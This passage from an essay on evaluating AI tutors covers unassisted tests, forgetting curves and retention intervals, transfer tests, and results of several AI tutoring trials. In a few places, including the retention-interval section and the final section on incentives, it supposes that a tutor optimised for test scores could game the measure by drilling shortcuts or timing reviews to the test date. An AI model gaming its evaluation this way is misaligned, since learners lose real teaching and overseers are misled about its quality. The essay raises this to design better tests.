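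The Turkish trial has the same limitation. GPT Base students may have learned something from each session and still learned less than the control group. To show an actual loss, the trial would need to compare their scores with their own earlier scores on equally hard problems, or with the scores of students who had done no practice.

An immediate test also can't show how long a deficit lasts. Someone used to instant answers may find the first unaided problem annoying but adjust by the tenth, and the gap would then close within the hour. If the AI group never learned the method, the gap could persist or grow. The Berlin students' gain might likewise have vanished by the following week, and GPT Tutor might have had benefits that appeared only later. The supervised tests that Rismanchian and colleagues analysed are some evidence of a longer-lasting effect, but the researchers couldn't link individual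 students' AI use to their later scores.

### The objection that people will always have the AI

If people will have AI for the rest of their lives, what they can do without it may be the wrong thing to measure.

A philosophical version of this argument draws on *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. To get to a museum, he looks up the address, whereas someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. They add that removing an external part of this kind reduces a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would. On this view, giving an unassisted test to someone who always works with AI is like judging Otto's memory after taking away his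 notebook.

But a chatbot is a less convincing case than the notebook. Otto accepted each entry as true when he wrote it down, so he relies on his own earlier judgement when he trusts the notebook. A chatbot's user is often reading a claim for the first time, so she has no earlier judgement of it to rely on.

The more familiar version of the argument is about calculators. Most adults rarely do long division by hand, and few people think they are worse off. Rismanchian and colleagues reply that a calculator takes over a narrow step while the student still decides how to solve the problem, whereas a chatbot can take over the whole problem. They also claim, without giving data, that calculators and search engines didn't cause the kind of decline in retention they found. Liu and colleagues reply differently, arguing that people need some skills to learn others. A pupil who can't handle fractions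 will struggle with algebra, even if she never needs to add two fractions by hand as an adult.

Someone who will always have AI may also need to check its work. The Turkish students weren't good at this. In the researchers' statistical model, students using GPT Base scored about 36 points above the control group on practice problems it never got wrong. The model implies that they scored about 9 points below the control group on problems where GPT Base always made a logical error. They seem to have often copied its answer without noticing it was wrong.

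That was GPT-4 in 2023, and current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. As AI gets more accurate, checking each answer becomes less useful. But a correct calculation can still answer the wrong question. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot what a positive test result means and tells it that 1 in 100 people have the disease. If the patient already has symptoms, that base rate is too low, so the chatbot's estimate of the patient's risk will be too low as well. The doctor needs to understand why the base rate matters to notice the problem, or to mention the symptoms in the first place.

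An unassisted test measures the ability to check AI answers only indirectly. Someone could solve problems well alone and still accept a fluent wrong answer from an AI. If checking is the skill that matters, it would be better to give people AI answers, some of them wrong, and see which errors they catch. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closer to this than an ordinary exam does, and those questions showed the largest gap.

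Outages are another reason to keep some unassisted ability. Bastani and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which recommended that pilots use autopilot less so that they could still fly safely when it failed. How much this matters depends on what happens during a failure. A pilot may have seconds to act, but someone who wants help with a spreadsheet can usually wait until the service is back.

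People also need to judge when to rely on AI, which is difficult if they don't know what they can do without it. The GPT Tutor students wrongly thought the tutor had significantly improved their exam performance, and the GPT Base students didn't realise they had done worse. After the unassisted Othello games, people who had earlier used the chatbot rated their success higher than the control group did, even though the two groups had played about equally well. Working alone can correct such beliefs. The player who had typed "now?" rated their success at 6 out of 7 after the assisted game and at 1 after the unassisted games.

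Despite these replies, the objection still holds when the AI will be available whenever the person needs the skill, mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, and nothing else the person wants to learn depends on the skill. An engineer who needs Trio for one small script, and can see at a glance whether the script works, has little reason to care how she would do on a quiz about Trio. A better test for her would measure how quickly and reliably she gets working code with the AI's help. Someone who will be responsible for a large Trio codebase has more reason to care, because she will have to find faults that neither she nor the AI noticed at first.

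But even where the objection holds, it is an objection to teaching the skill, and it doesn't help a school choose between two tutors. If learners could use a capable chatbot during the test, both tutors' learners would get nearly every medical-test problem right, and the scores would measure the chatbot's ability instead of the tutors' teaching. A school that expects its pupils to use AI as adults can run a second test with AI allowed and report the two scores separately.

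## Waiting before the test

If a learner takes an unassisted test a minute after a lesson with an AI tutor, some of her answers may come from working memory, the small store that holds a phone number while you dial it. Working memory lasts for seconds or minutes, so a short break with an unrelated task should clear it.

Cues from the lesson last longer. A learner who has just spent an hour on Bayes's theorem knows what the next question is about before she reads it, and the tutor's wording is still fresh. A week later, after lessons in several other subjects, the question itself has to bring the method to mind. (A test with "Bayes's theorem" printed at the top would give the cue back, however long the wait.)

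A delay also reduces the effect of fluency. Just after a lesson, a learner can recall a formula easily whether or not they will remember it later. That ease fades over the following days, and it fades fastest when storage strength is low, so a later score better predicts what the learner will keep.

Some shortcuts still work after a delay. Krueger's experiment with word lists suggests that a tutor that drills a formula for long enough may keep some of its lead on a delayed test.

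### A forgetting curve

People forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, fitted a curve with this shape to the results of 1,354 people who had learned obscure facts:

share recalled after t days = A × (1 + 0.011t)^(−R)

A is the share recalled at the start, R is the rate of forgetting, and 0.011 sets the time scale. The fitted value of R was about 2.10 for people who studied the facts twice on one day and 1.17 for people who left a week between the two sessions.

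Suppose two lessons lead to these two rates of forgetting, and both groups of learners score 80% on a test straight afterwards. The curve then gives these scores:

| Time since the lesson | Faster forgetting (R = 2.10) | Slower forgetting (R = 1.17) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 1 week | 68% | 73% | 5 points |
| 30 days | 44% | 57% | 13 points |
| 80 days | 21% | 38% | 17 points |
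| 1 year | 3% | 12% | 9 points |

An immediate test couldn't distinguish between these lessons. A 5-point difference after a week would be easy to miss in a class of thirty. The difference is largest after about 80 days and then shrinks as both groups approach zero, so a longer wait isn't always better.

Only the two rates come from data, and those data are about trivia, such as which European nation eats the most spicy Mexican food. Cepeda and colleagues also say that other curves fit about as well. People may forget isolated facts faster than methods they understand. But the pattern also occurs with real lessons, as in Ruscio's experiment on Bayesian reasoning.

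### How long to wait

The time between the end of the lesson and the test is called the retention interval. The same experiment by Cepeda and colleagues shows how much test results depend on it. Participants studied 32 facts until they had recalled each one correctly, reviewed them after a gap of between a few minutes and 105 days, and took a final test 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after the review. Everyone had the same amount of review. The last two columns of the table below compare the best gap tested with no gap.

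| Days from review to test | Best gap before the review (estimated, for recall) | Improvement in recall | Improvement on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 days | 10% | 1% |
| 35 | 8 days | 59% | 10% |
| 70 | 12 days | 111% | 31% |
| 350 | 27 days | 77% | 60% |

No single gap was best for every test date. A tutor that brings learners back after three days would do well on a test a week later, while one that brings them back after four weeks would do better on a test the following year. Choosing a retention interval therefore means deciding when people will need the knowledge. If a school teaches a topic in March and its pupils sit the exam in June, three months is about right. A nurse who will use a procedure on the ward next week needs a much shorter test. (A fixed date also gives a tutor something to time its reviews to, which is a way of gaming the test.)

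A short wait can also hide large differences, especially on multiple-choice tests. After a week, the best gap improved multiple-choice scores by only 1%, presumably because most people could still pick the right answer out of five. After 350 days, the improvement was 60%. Recall tests showed a difference sooner.

If nobody knows when the knowledge will be needed, a month seems a sensible default delay. In the example above, the two groups' average scores are far apart by then and neither is close to zero. More of the learners will also still be available to take the test than after a year.

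Testing the same people after a day, a week and a month slows their forgetting, because each test gives them practice in recalling the material. Cepeda and colleagues avoided this by assigning different people to different test dates. If learners can use a tutor whenever they like, researchers have to measure the wait from each learner's last session. Otherwise, someone who used the tutor the night before the test would count as having waited a month.

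### Announced and surprise tests

Telling learners about a test in advance changes what it measures. Lindsey (2014) reports that when study software let students choose which chapter to work on, they concentrated on the one with a quiz coming up. An announced test a month after a lesson may therefore mostly measure what people revised the night before. If the groups being compared revise from the same textbook, their scores will tend to converge. If they revise with a chatbot, their scores will reflect its teaching as well as the tutor's.

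A surprise test avoids most of this, but people may not try if they see no reason to. It is also hard to repeat, since a class that has had one surprise test will suspect another. And it doesn't show how much faster people relearn something they once understood. Someone who understood a topic in March may need only half an hour to get it back in June, whereas someone who never understood it would have to start again. An announced test with a fixed amount of revision time could measure this difference.

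A school could also announce a test for some point in the term without giving the date or the topics. Pupils would then have a reason to take it seriously but little chance to cram for it. The trials of AI that included a delay have used both announced and surprise tests, but none compared the two.

### Trials of AI that waited

*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports a Brazilian trial in which students who had studied with ChatGPT did worse on a test about 45 days later than students who had studied without it. Barcaui randomly assigned 120 business undergraduates to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI, either with ChatGPT or without any chatbot. Of these, 85 took the later test, a surprise set of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the other group 68.5%, an effect size of 0.68.

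Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the trial can't show this because it reports no test taken right after the students studied. The paper's forgetting curves simply start both groups at 100%. The ChatGPT group also reported studying for 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the other group, so they may have learned less to begin with. Adjusting for study time reduces the gap in scores from 11 points to 6.5.

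The paper also gives a t-statistic of 4.9 for the difference in study time, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 11. Each student was assigned one topic but tested on all of them, so it is unclear how much of the tested material each had studied. The trial is a reason to worry about unrestricted use of ChatGPT for coursework, but it provides little evidence about forgetting.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) did test students at both times and found a lasting gain. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half of the sessions allowed any AI tool and provided a ChatGPT account, and the other half banned AI. Nobody could use AI or notes in the tests.

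Right after the lesson, the control group got 56.3% of five multiple-choice questions right, and the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later, on ten new questions, the control group got 49.5% right and the AI group scored 5.1 points higher. Both leads equal 0.27 standard deviations, because scores on the longer test were less spread out. Students knew there would be a second session but not that it would include a test, and only 5% looked anything up between the sessions.

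The immediate gain may be an overestimate. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules of the first test (roughly 17%, against 5% of the control group), and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to about a third of the AI group's lead, or 2.2 points. Subtracting that leaves 4.5 points, which is no more than the lead a week later. So the gain may not have faded, at least over a week and on multiple-choice questions, which is where Cepeda and colleagues found it hardest to see differences in forgetting.

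About a third of the students who used AI had it do the work for them, often by drafting text. Graders rated their first essays 0.54 standard deviations better than the control group's, but this lead had disappeared a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. Losing the AI probably explains this better than the week's delay, because the first essays were partly ChatGPT's work. On the knowledge tests, these students' lead shrank from 0.33 standard deviations to 0.19. The lead of students who had used AI to support their own work shrank by about the same amount, from 0.44 to 0.29. The first group therefore showed no sign of forgetting faster, although both groups were small and the students had chosen how to use the AI.

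A trial in Tennessee found a large improvement during practice that had no visible effect a week later. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 6,000 middle-school pupils who spent one class period on NUMI, a mathematics platform with videos, exercises and worked solutions. The researchers randomly gave some pupils an AI tutor that offered hints and walked them through their mistakes. Separately, they randomly assigned some pupils to a "mastery" rule that required three correct answers in a row before moving on.

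Among pupils without AI, the mastery rule raised the share who answered three questions in a row correctly on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points. A developer optimising a platform for such streaks would have adopted the rule. But on an announced test a week later, pupils who had practised under the rule did no better than those who hadn't.

Forgetting is only one possible reason, because some pupils may have reached a streak without ever understanding the method. The rule kept them answering similar questions until they succeeded. If a pupil has a 50% chance of getting each question right, the chance of three correct answers in a row is 25% within five questions and 51% within ten. A delayed test can show that a streak was a poor sign of learning, but not whether the pupil forgot the method or never understood it.

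On its own, the AI tutor made no clear difference to later scores. Among pupils under the mastery rule, those with the tutor scored 40.2% on the question about the first exercise they had practised, and those without it scored 37.0%. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065). It is small, but practice itself added only about 4 points on that exercise for pupils with neither the tutor nor the rule.

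The researchers' analysis plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), specifies a different main outcome, namely how much better pupils did on the topic they had practised than on one they hadn't. On that outcome, even the combination of AI and mastery had no clear effect. The plan is dated 9 April, six days after the last week of testing ended, so it gives less protection than usual against choosing an analysis to suit the results.

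These trials measured the effects of an hour or a few hours of study. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 secondary students in a Chinese county over 30 months and compared those who took up AI with those who never did. Within about six months of starting, AI users' homework scores had risen by 18%, while their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Their entrance exam scores fell more slowly. Among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, scores were down by 24% on the high-school entrance exam and 18% on the college one.

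The slower decline makes sense because the entrance exams cover several years of work, including what students learned before they had AI. These students kept using AI throughout, so the decline isn't evidence of forgetting. The relevant delay is the time since they started using it, and a one-month trial would have found only a small part of the eventual effect.

The study wasn't randomised, and students reported their own start dates. A student who loses interest in school might take up AI and stop revising at the same time, which would make AI look more harmful than it is. Strömberg and colleagues reply that the two groups had nearly identical scores beforehand, and that only five students who weren't using AI saw their scores drop by more than 20% over six months. Still, a fall of 1.4 standard deviations in average monthly exam scores is enormous for any influence on education. They say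 it would be about half that if measured against the spread of scores within a single subject, but even that would be very large. The estimates for the entrance exams come from weaker comparisons than those for the monthly exams.

The effect of delay varies. The advantage from rereading became a disadvantage in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments, but the advantage from AI at Middlebury lasted. If waiting always turned a gain into a loss, a developer could run only the immediate quiz and keep whichever tutor did worse. The delayed test is worth the trouble because some early gains last and others don't.

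### What happens in between

Pupils keep learning between the lesson and the delayed test. If a teacher goes over the topic again in that time, pupils who had the worse tutor may catch up, and the test will understate the difference between the tutors. Later teaching can also widen the gap if the next topic builds on this one and only some pupils can follow it. Random assignment within each class makes later teaching similar for both groups on average, but it can't undo either effect.

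The Tennessee comparison of practised and unpractised topics deals with part of this problem. Each pupil answered questions on both, so a good night's sleep or a general improvement in mathematics would raise both scores and mostly cancel out. The comparison doesn't help if the teacher reteaches only one of the topics. Asking learners what they did in the meantime, as Contractor and Reyes did, is an easy additional check.

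Some benefits can also fade from test scores and reappear years later in other outcomes. The best-known evidence comes from a 1980s experiment that randomly assigned more than 11,000 Tennessee children to classes between kindergarten and third grade. *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?* (Chetty et al., 2011) linked those children to their adult tax records. Being in a better class, as judged by classmates' end-of-year test scores, raised a child's own scores at first. The advantage faded in later grades, but as adults these children earned more and were more likely to have gone to college. The researchers suggest that good classes also improved things like effort and behaviour, and that those improvements lasted.

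A delayed test that shows no difference therefore doesn't prove that a lesson did no lasting good. But those children spent a year or more with a teacher and classmates. A developer whose tutor shows no benefit after a month could claim that it has built similar hidden qualities in its students, but nobody should believe this until the developer has measured them.

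## Setting unfamiliar problems

Even a month later and without the AI, Tutor A's learners could do well on ten more medical-test problems with new percentages, because they would only need to remember the three slots. A problem that looks nothing like the lesson is harder. *Transfer*, a research review for biology teachers, divides the use of old knowledge in a new situation into three steps: recognising that the knowledge is relevant, recalling it, and applying it. Waiting before the test mainly makes recall harder, while changing the problem mainly makes recognition and application harder. A learner who has drilled one kind of question has had little practice at recognising when to use the method.

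### How far is far transfer?

Near transfer is applying a lesson to a problem that has the same structure as those taught and looks similar. Far transfer is applying it where the subject, format, setting or purpose differs and nothing signals that the lesson applies.

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether far transfer happens. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blame the lack of progress on researchers comparing very different things under one name. They propose nine dimensions for classifying a study. Three concern what the learner carries over: the kind of skill (such as a fixed procedure or a general principle), the change that counts as success (such as more speed, more accuracy or a better approach), and the demands on memory, including whether the learner has to find the right method herself. The other six concern how far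 the new situation differs from the lesson in subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and format.

A situation can be near on some of these dimensions and far on others. The biology review gives the example of a student who learns basic genetics and then, over the winter break, talks to a relative about whether an expected baby will have brown eyes. The subject is almost the same as in the course, but the place, purpose and format differ.

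Here are four questions that a school could set for the learners of Tutor A and Tutor B, from nearest to farthest:

1. A disease affects 2 people in 100. A test detects it in 80% of people who have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of people who don't. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease? (About 14%.)
2. One in 2,000 people at a football ground is banned from it. A camera flags 95% of banned fans and 1% of everyone else. It flags a man at the gate. How likely is he to be banned? (About 4.5%.)
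3. Priya and Tom use the same spam filter. Nearly everything in Tom's junk folder is spam, but half of the messages in Priya's are genuine. Priya thinks her filter is broken. What else could explain the difference? (She may receive very little spam, so the filter's mistakes make up more of the folder.)
4. Of the cyclists who went to hospital after accidents in a town last year, 70% were wearing helmets. A councillor concludes that helmets are useless. Do you agree? (Not without knowing how many of the town's cyclists wear helmets.)

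| Question | Subject | Format | Purpose | Signal that the lesson applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New percentages | Same as the lesson | Same | Exercise | The wording of the lesson |
| Football | Security | Same | Exercise | Three percentages and "how likely" |
| Junk mail | Email | Explanation, no numbers | Solving a practical puzzle | A filter that makes mistakes |
| Helmets | Road safety | Opinion, in a survey on local transport | Judging a public argument | None |

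The helmet question and Tutor B's picture of 10,000 people both depend on the idea that a large group can produce most of the cases even if each member's risk is low. If 90% of the town's cyclists wear helmets, the other 10% account for 30% of the injured. If both groups ride equally often, those without helmets are nearly four times as likely to end up in hospital. But the question contains no mention of a test, a false alarm or a base rate.

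A problem's wording doesn't determine the place, time or social setting of the test. A school could ask about helmets in class the next morning, or have a stranger ask by telephone a month later, which would test much farther transfer.

These four questions are easy to rank because the subject, the format and the signal mostly change together. A worried friend asking what her own positive result means would be harder to place, because the subject matches the lesson but almost everything else differs. Barnett and Ceci therefore argue that estimating a single effect size for far transfer is misguided. A developer who claims that a tutor produces far transfer should have to say on which dimensions. Researchers have often been no clearer. Dinsmore et al. (2014) cite a review of transfer studies from 2003 to 2009, which found that many gave no conceptual definition of transfer.

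A question can also be too far from the lesson to be useful. The biology review describes an experiment by Wooldridge and colleagues in which practice questions on one concept didn't help students with another concept from the same textbook section. The review treats this as a failure of far transfer. A simpler explanation is that knowing one fact about evolution often doesn't help you work out another. If a test contained only questions like that, every tutor would seem equally useless, so whoever writes a far question should be able to say which idea from the lesson would solve it.

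### Having knowledge and noticing that it applies

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) showed how often people fail to use what they know. Their participants tried to solve a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

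Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will blow up a large force but let small groups pass, so he sends his army down many roads at once in small groups. The solution is the same as the doctor's, although the story has nothing to do with medicine.

| What participants had | Share who found the solution |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% of 50 |
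| The story in front of them, and advice that it might help | 76% of 47 |
| The story memorised with two others, no hint | 20% of 15 |
| The story memorised with two others, and a hint | 92% of 12 |

The last two rows matter most. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, and they started the puzzle only a few minutes after the memory task, so forgetting can't explain the difference. The hint said only that one of the earlier stories might help, not which one or how. Twelve of the 15 people who got no hint said using the stories had not occurred to them. Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of the three who succeeded had used the general's story.

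The groups were small, and the unprompted rate varied. When participants memorised only the general's story, 41% of 17 people found the solution without a hint. Pedone et al. (2001) report that typically about 10% of participants solve the problem with no story, about 30% solve it with a very dissimilar story, and roughly another 50% solve it after a hint. On those figures, about half of the participants had the knowledge to solve the problem but did not notice that it applied.

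Changing when people read the story didn't help either. Gick and Holyoak had another group start on the puzzle, stop to memorise the story, which contained the answer, and then return to the puzzle. Only 35% then found the solution.

Even when people notice that an old case is relevant, they still have to work out how it corresponds to the new one, and they sometimes fail. In another version of the story, the general divides his army to stage a parade that the whole country can see. The troops move in the same way but for a different reason, and only 49% of people who read that version found the solution, even though they were told the story might help.

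A single cue in a problem can greatly change how people answer it. Psychologists at the University of Michigan asked students why a traveller who returns to a restaurant after an excellent first meal is usually disappointed. Part of the answer is chance, since even an average restaurant serves an excellent meal now and then. Only about 5% of students who had never taken a college statistics course mentioned chance. In another version, where the traveller couldn't read the menu and chose his meals by dropping a pencil on it, about half of the untrained students mentioned it. But their explanations were no better, so the pencil seems to have helped them notice that chance was relevant without helping them explain how.

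The medical wording of a near question gives learners the same sort of help. A tester can find out how much this help matters by setting the helmet question twice, first with no comment and then with a note that a lesson from last month may be useful. A learner who succeeds only with the note understands the idea but doesn't spot where it applies, and probably needs more varied examples. A learner who fails both times may never have understood the idea and needs it explained again.

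### Transfer outside the course

Some lessons do carry over into very different settings. The same Michigan psychologists randomly selected 193 male students from an introductory statistics course and telephoned about half in the first week of the semester and the rest in the last. The interviewer said she was surveying students' opinions on sports and began with two ordinary questions about sporting controversies. No student voiced suspicion that the survey was about statistics.

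One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. The statistical answer is that a player who wins the award has probably had an exceptional year. The best of twenty tutors on a quiz tends to look better than it is for the same reason. The share of students who gave a statistical answer rose from 16% in the first week to 37% in the last week. On a question about unusually high batting averages early in the season, the share rose from 50% to 70%. Two other questions showed no effect, and the psychologists couldn't explain why.

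This is far transfer on nearly every dimension except time. The subject, place, purpose and format all differed from the course, and nothing in the call suggested that statistics was relevant. The experiment had no comparison group of students who weren't taking statistics, so something else that happened during the semester could have caused the increase, though it is hard to think what. Even at the end of the course, 63% of students still gave no statistical answer to the question about rookies.

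Longer training may have larger effects. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, studied how graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry reasoned about everyday events. They found large effects from training in psychology and medicine, where students constantly have to draw conclusions from uncertain evidence.

Training that tries to improve a general mental ability has much worse results. Working-memory programmes, for instance, have people practise holding longer and longer sequences in mind. In 2016 Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme pooled results from 87 publications on these programmes. People got better at similar memory tasks, but there was no convincing evidence that they got better at reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic when the comparison group had also done some kind of training. In 2019 Sala and colleagues combined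 meta-analyses of several kinds of cognitive training and found an average far-transfer effect of about zero after allowing for placebo effects and publication bias.

Some psychologists doubt far transfer more generally. Detterman (1993) argues that people rarely apply what they learn in one situation to another. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* notes that other researchers think transfer is everywhere if we know where to look. The telephone survey is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Detterman's view, but its result is much too modest to justify assuming that a good lesson will transfer by itself.

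Statistics courses probably transfer better than memory exercises because they teach a rule that applies to baseball, whereas memory exercises don't teach arithmetic. Tutor B's lesson also teaches a rule that applies elsewhere, but it lasts an hour instead of a semester and uses a single example. According to the biology review, Gick and Holyoak later found that stating the principle behind a story didn't improve transfer, while giving several examples with different surfaces did. Tutor B's students would therefore have a better chance on the helmet question if the lesson added examples about an email filter and a burglar alarm than if it explained the medical test three times.

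### Tests built around the lesson

Most evaluations of teaching use tests much closer to the lesson than this, which makes their effects look larger. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, reviewed 50 controlled evaluations of computer tutors, nearly all older than today's language models. The median effect size was 0.66, which would be very large for a school programme. But the average was about 0.7 on tests that researchers or teachers developed locally, and only about 0.1 on standardised tests.

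The pattern extends beyond computer tutors. Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education*, compared 645 studies of educational programmes and found that effects were about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests.

One explanation is that researchers write tests that favour their own programme, often without meaning to. They know the lesson's content and wording, so their questions use the same terms, layouts and types of problem. The control group may have learned as much about the subject without ever seeing those features.

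A second explanation, which involves no unfairness, is that a lesson's topic may be only a small part of a broader exam. Suppose a lesson raises the average score on its own topic from 50% to 70%, and the standard deviation of scores is 20 points. The effect size is 1.0. If the topic makes up a tenth of a national exam and scores on the rest stay the same, the average exam score rises by 2 points. If the standard deviation on the exam is 15 points, the effect size is only 0.13, even though the pupils learned the same amount.

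A standardised test therefore differs from a test of far transfer. It covers many topics, often with quite conventional questions, whereas the helmet question covers one idea in an unfamiliar form. If a tutor taught one topic deeply, its learners could do well on the helmet question with little change in their national exam scores. Drilling every standard question type could raise those scores a lot but leave learners unable to answer the helmet question.

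Effect sizes from different tests shouldn't be compared as if they measured the same thing. The Florida trial of mixed mathematics practice found an effect size of 0.83 on new problems of the types students had practised, and the biology review points out that the trial didn't investigate transfer as such. A tutor with an effect size of 0.2 on the helmet question might have done something more valuable than one with 0.8 on new percentages.

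For comparing two tutors, a sensible arrangement is to have somebody who hasn't seen either tutor's lessons write the questions from a description of the topic. This person could write questions at several distances, and the school could report a score for each. A single average would hide where a tutor's advantage stops. (Independent authorship doesn't prevent a tutor from coaching learners for the whole family of questions that such a person is likely to write, which is a separate problem.)

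### How far the AI trials went

The best-known AI trial to report a transfer result took place in five UK secondary schools in 2025. It tested LearnLM, a Google model further trained for teaching, on the mathematics platform Eedi. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) randomly assigned 165 students aged 13 to 15 to get either pre-written hints or a chat with a tutor whenever they got the first question in a unit wrong. Each chat session was randomly assigned to a human tutor or LearnLM. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before it was sent and approved about 76% of them with at most a tiny edit.

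| Share of students who were correct | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, straight after help | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one question in the unit after help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The human tutors' lead over hints fell from 26 points on the same question to 4.5 points on the next unit, a large drop for a very small change in the test. A student who has just discussed a question with a tutor is very likely to get it right, whether or not she could answer another one. The students with hints were also more likely to fail the retry and receive a new question on the same topic, which gave them more chances to practise within the unit.

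The trial's most widely noticed result is LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next unit. The 95% credible interval is from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, and the researchers put the probability that LearnLM was really ahead at 93.6%. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, and it applies to LearnLM working with an expert supervisor who could rewrite anything it drafted.

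The researchers call this outcome "knowledge transfer" and say that it reflects a more durable understanding. However, the test was fairly close to the lesson. Each unit built on the one before, and the questions came on the same platform in the same multiple-choice format. Students moved on as soon as they had answered a question correctly or run out of questions, so the next unit could begin within minutes. The trial set no waiting period to test whether the understanding lasted. The change of topic meant that students had to do more than repeat the same type of problem, but the test did not show whether they would use the mathematics outside a mathematics lesson. The researchers acknowledge that the design gives only a partial view of learning, and recommend following students for several months with external tests.

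*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes a four-week fact-checking study by Rani and colleagues in which people discussed claims with an AI. Participants' judgements improved while they had its help. But their accuracy before getting help didn't detectably improve from one session to the next, and their accuracy on new items immediately after using the AI fell over the four weeks.

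The claims were new, but the task was still to judge a claim, so this was a fairly near-transfer test in purpose and probably in format. The lack of improvement isn't surprising if people mainly learned which claims were true, because knowing that one headline is false is almost no help in judging the next. A method could transfer, such as looking up who is behind a claim and what other sources say about it, but an AI that gives a verdict with a good explanation may never get people to practise it.

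The study doesn't show that using the AI made people worse at judging claims. Trattner points out that it had no comparison group that went without AI for the four weeks, so the decline might have had another cause, such as boredom or harder items. He proposes comparing AI users with people who practise checking claims by themselves and people who do something unrelated, and later testing everyone on new claims.

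The exam in the Turkish trial tested even nearer transfer, since each problem closely resembled a practice problem. None of the AI trials described so far included anything comparable to the helmet question, so they provide evidence about whether AI help carries over to similar work, but very little about whether it produces understanding people can use in an unfamiliar setting.

### Readiness to learn something new

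Bransford and Schwartz (1999), in *Rethinking Transfer*, object that most transfer tests don't let people use anything they could learn from. Outside an exam, someone with an unfamiliar problem can look things up, ask questions and try again. A lesson might help her quickly learn what she needs even if it doesn't enable her to solve the problem immediately, and these tests would not detect that benefit.

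One study asked fifth-graders and college students to plan how to protect bald eagles from extinction. Both groups produced poor plans, and there was no sign in the plans that the college students' extra years of schooling had helped. A difference appeared when the students were asked what they would want to find out. The children mostly asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students asked how eagles depend on their habitat. Answers to the college students' questions would have helped them write a much better plan.

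Bransford and Schwartz suggest putting a learning resource into the test and measuring how much people gain from it. Schwartz and Martin (2004), in *Inventing to Prepare for Future Learning*, tried this with ninth-grade statistics students. Some students tried to invent their own way to compare scores from different scales, while others were shown a method and practised it. For part of each group, the test included a worked example that could help with a later problem. The students who had tried to invent a method did better on that problem than those who had practised one, but only if their test included the worked example.

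A school could similarly test whether Tutor A's or Tutor B's learners get more out of a page of new material. The page might explain that a doctor can repeat a medical test, and that the second result is more informative if its errors are independent of the first test's. Learners would then work out how likely someone is to be ill after two positive results. Tutor B's learners can start from the 90 ill and 495 healthy people who tested positive the first time. Retesting them would give 81 true positives and about 25 false ones, so the chance of illness is about 77%. Tutor A's learners can get the same answer from the formula, but only if they realise that the 15% from the first test is now the base rate.

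The page has to be the same for everyone, which rules out a chatbot. An unassisted test can include a fixed page as long as the access rule mentions it.

The objection justifies adding such questions but not dropping the sealed-off ones. A doctor who doesn't notice that base rates matter won't look for a page about them, however quickly she would learn from it. A readiness test gives her the page, so it doesn't test whether she would notice, which is where most of Gick and Holyoak's participants failed. The resource can also hide a difference between tutors if it is so clear that everybody learns the idea from it. Fast readers will also gain more from it, whichever tutor they had.

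Giving the page to a random half of each tutor's learners would help separate what they already knew from what they learned during the test. It would also halve the size of each group, making small differences between tutors harder to detect.

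## Why shortcuts pay less when the three conditions are combined

Lesson time is limited, and a minute spent drilling a formula can't also be spent explaining why false alarms matter. If developers train a tutor on test scores, it will tend to learn whichever use of a minute raises scores more. A stricter test helps only if a minute of real teaching raises scores on it more than a minute spent on a shortcut does.

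### Paying for what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out a standard economic model of this problem, in which an agent divides attention among several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them. In one example, a teacher's pay depends on pupils' test scores. The test measures basic skills, but the school also wants the teacher to promote curiosity and creative thinking.

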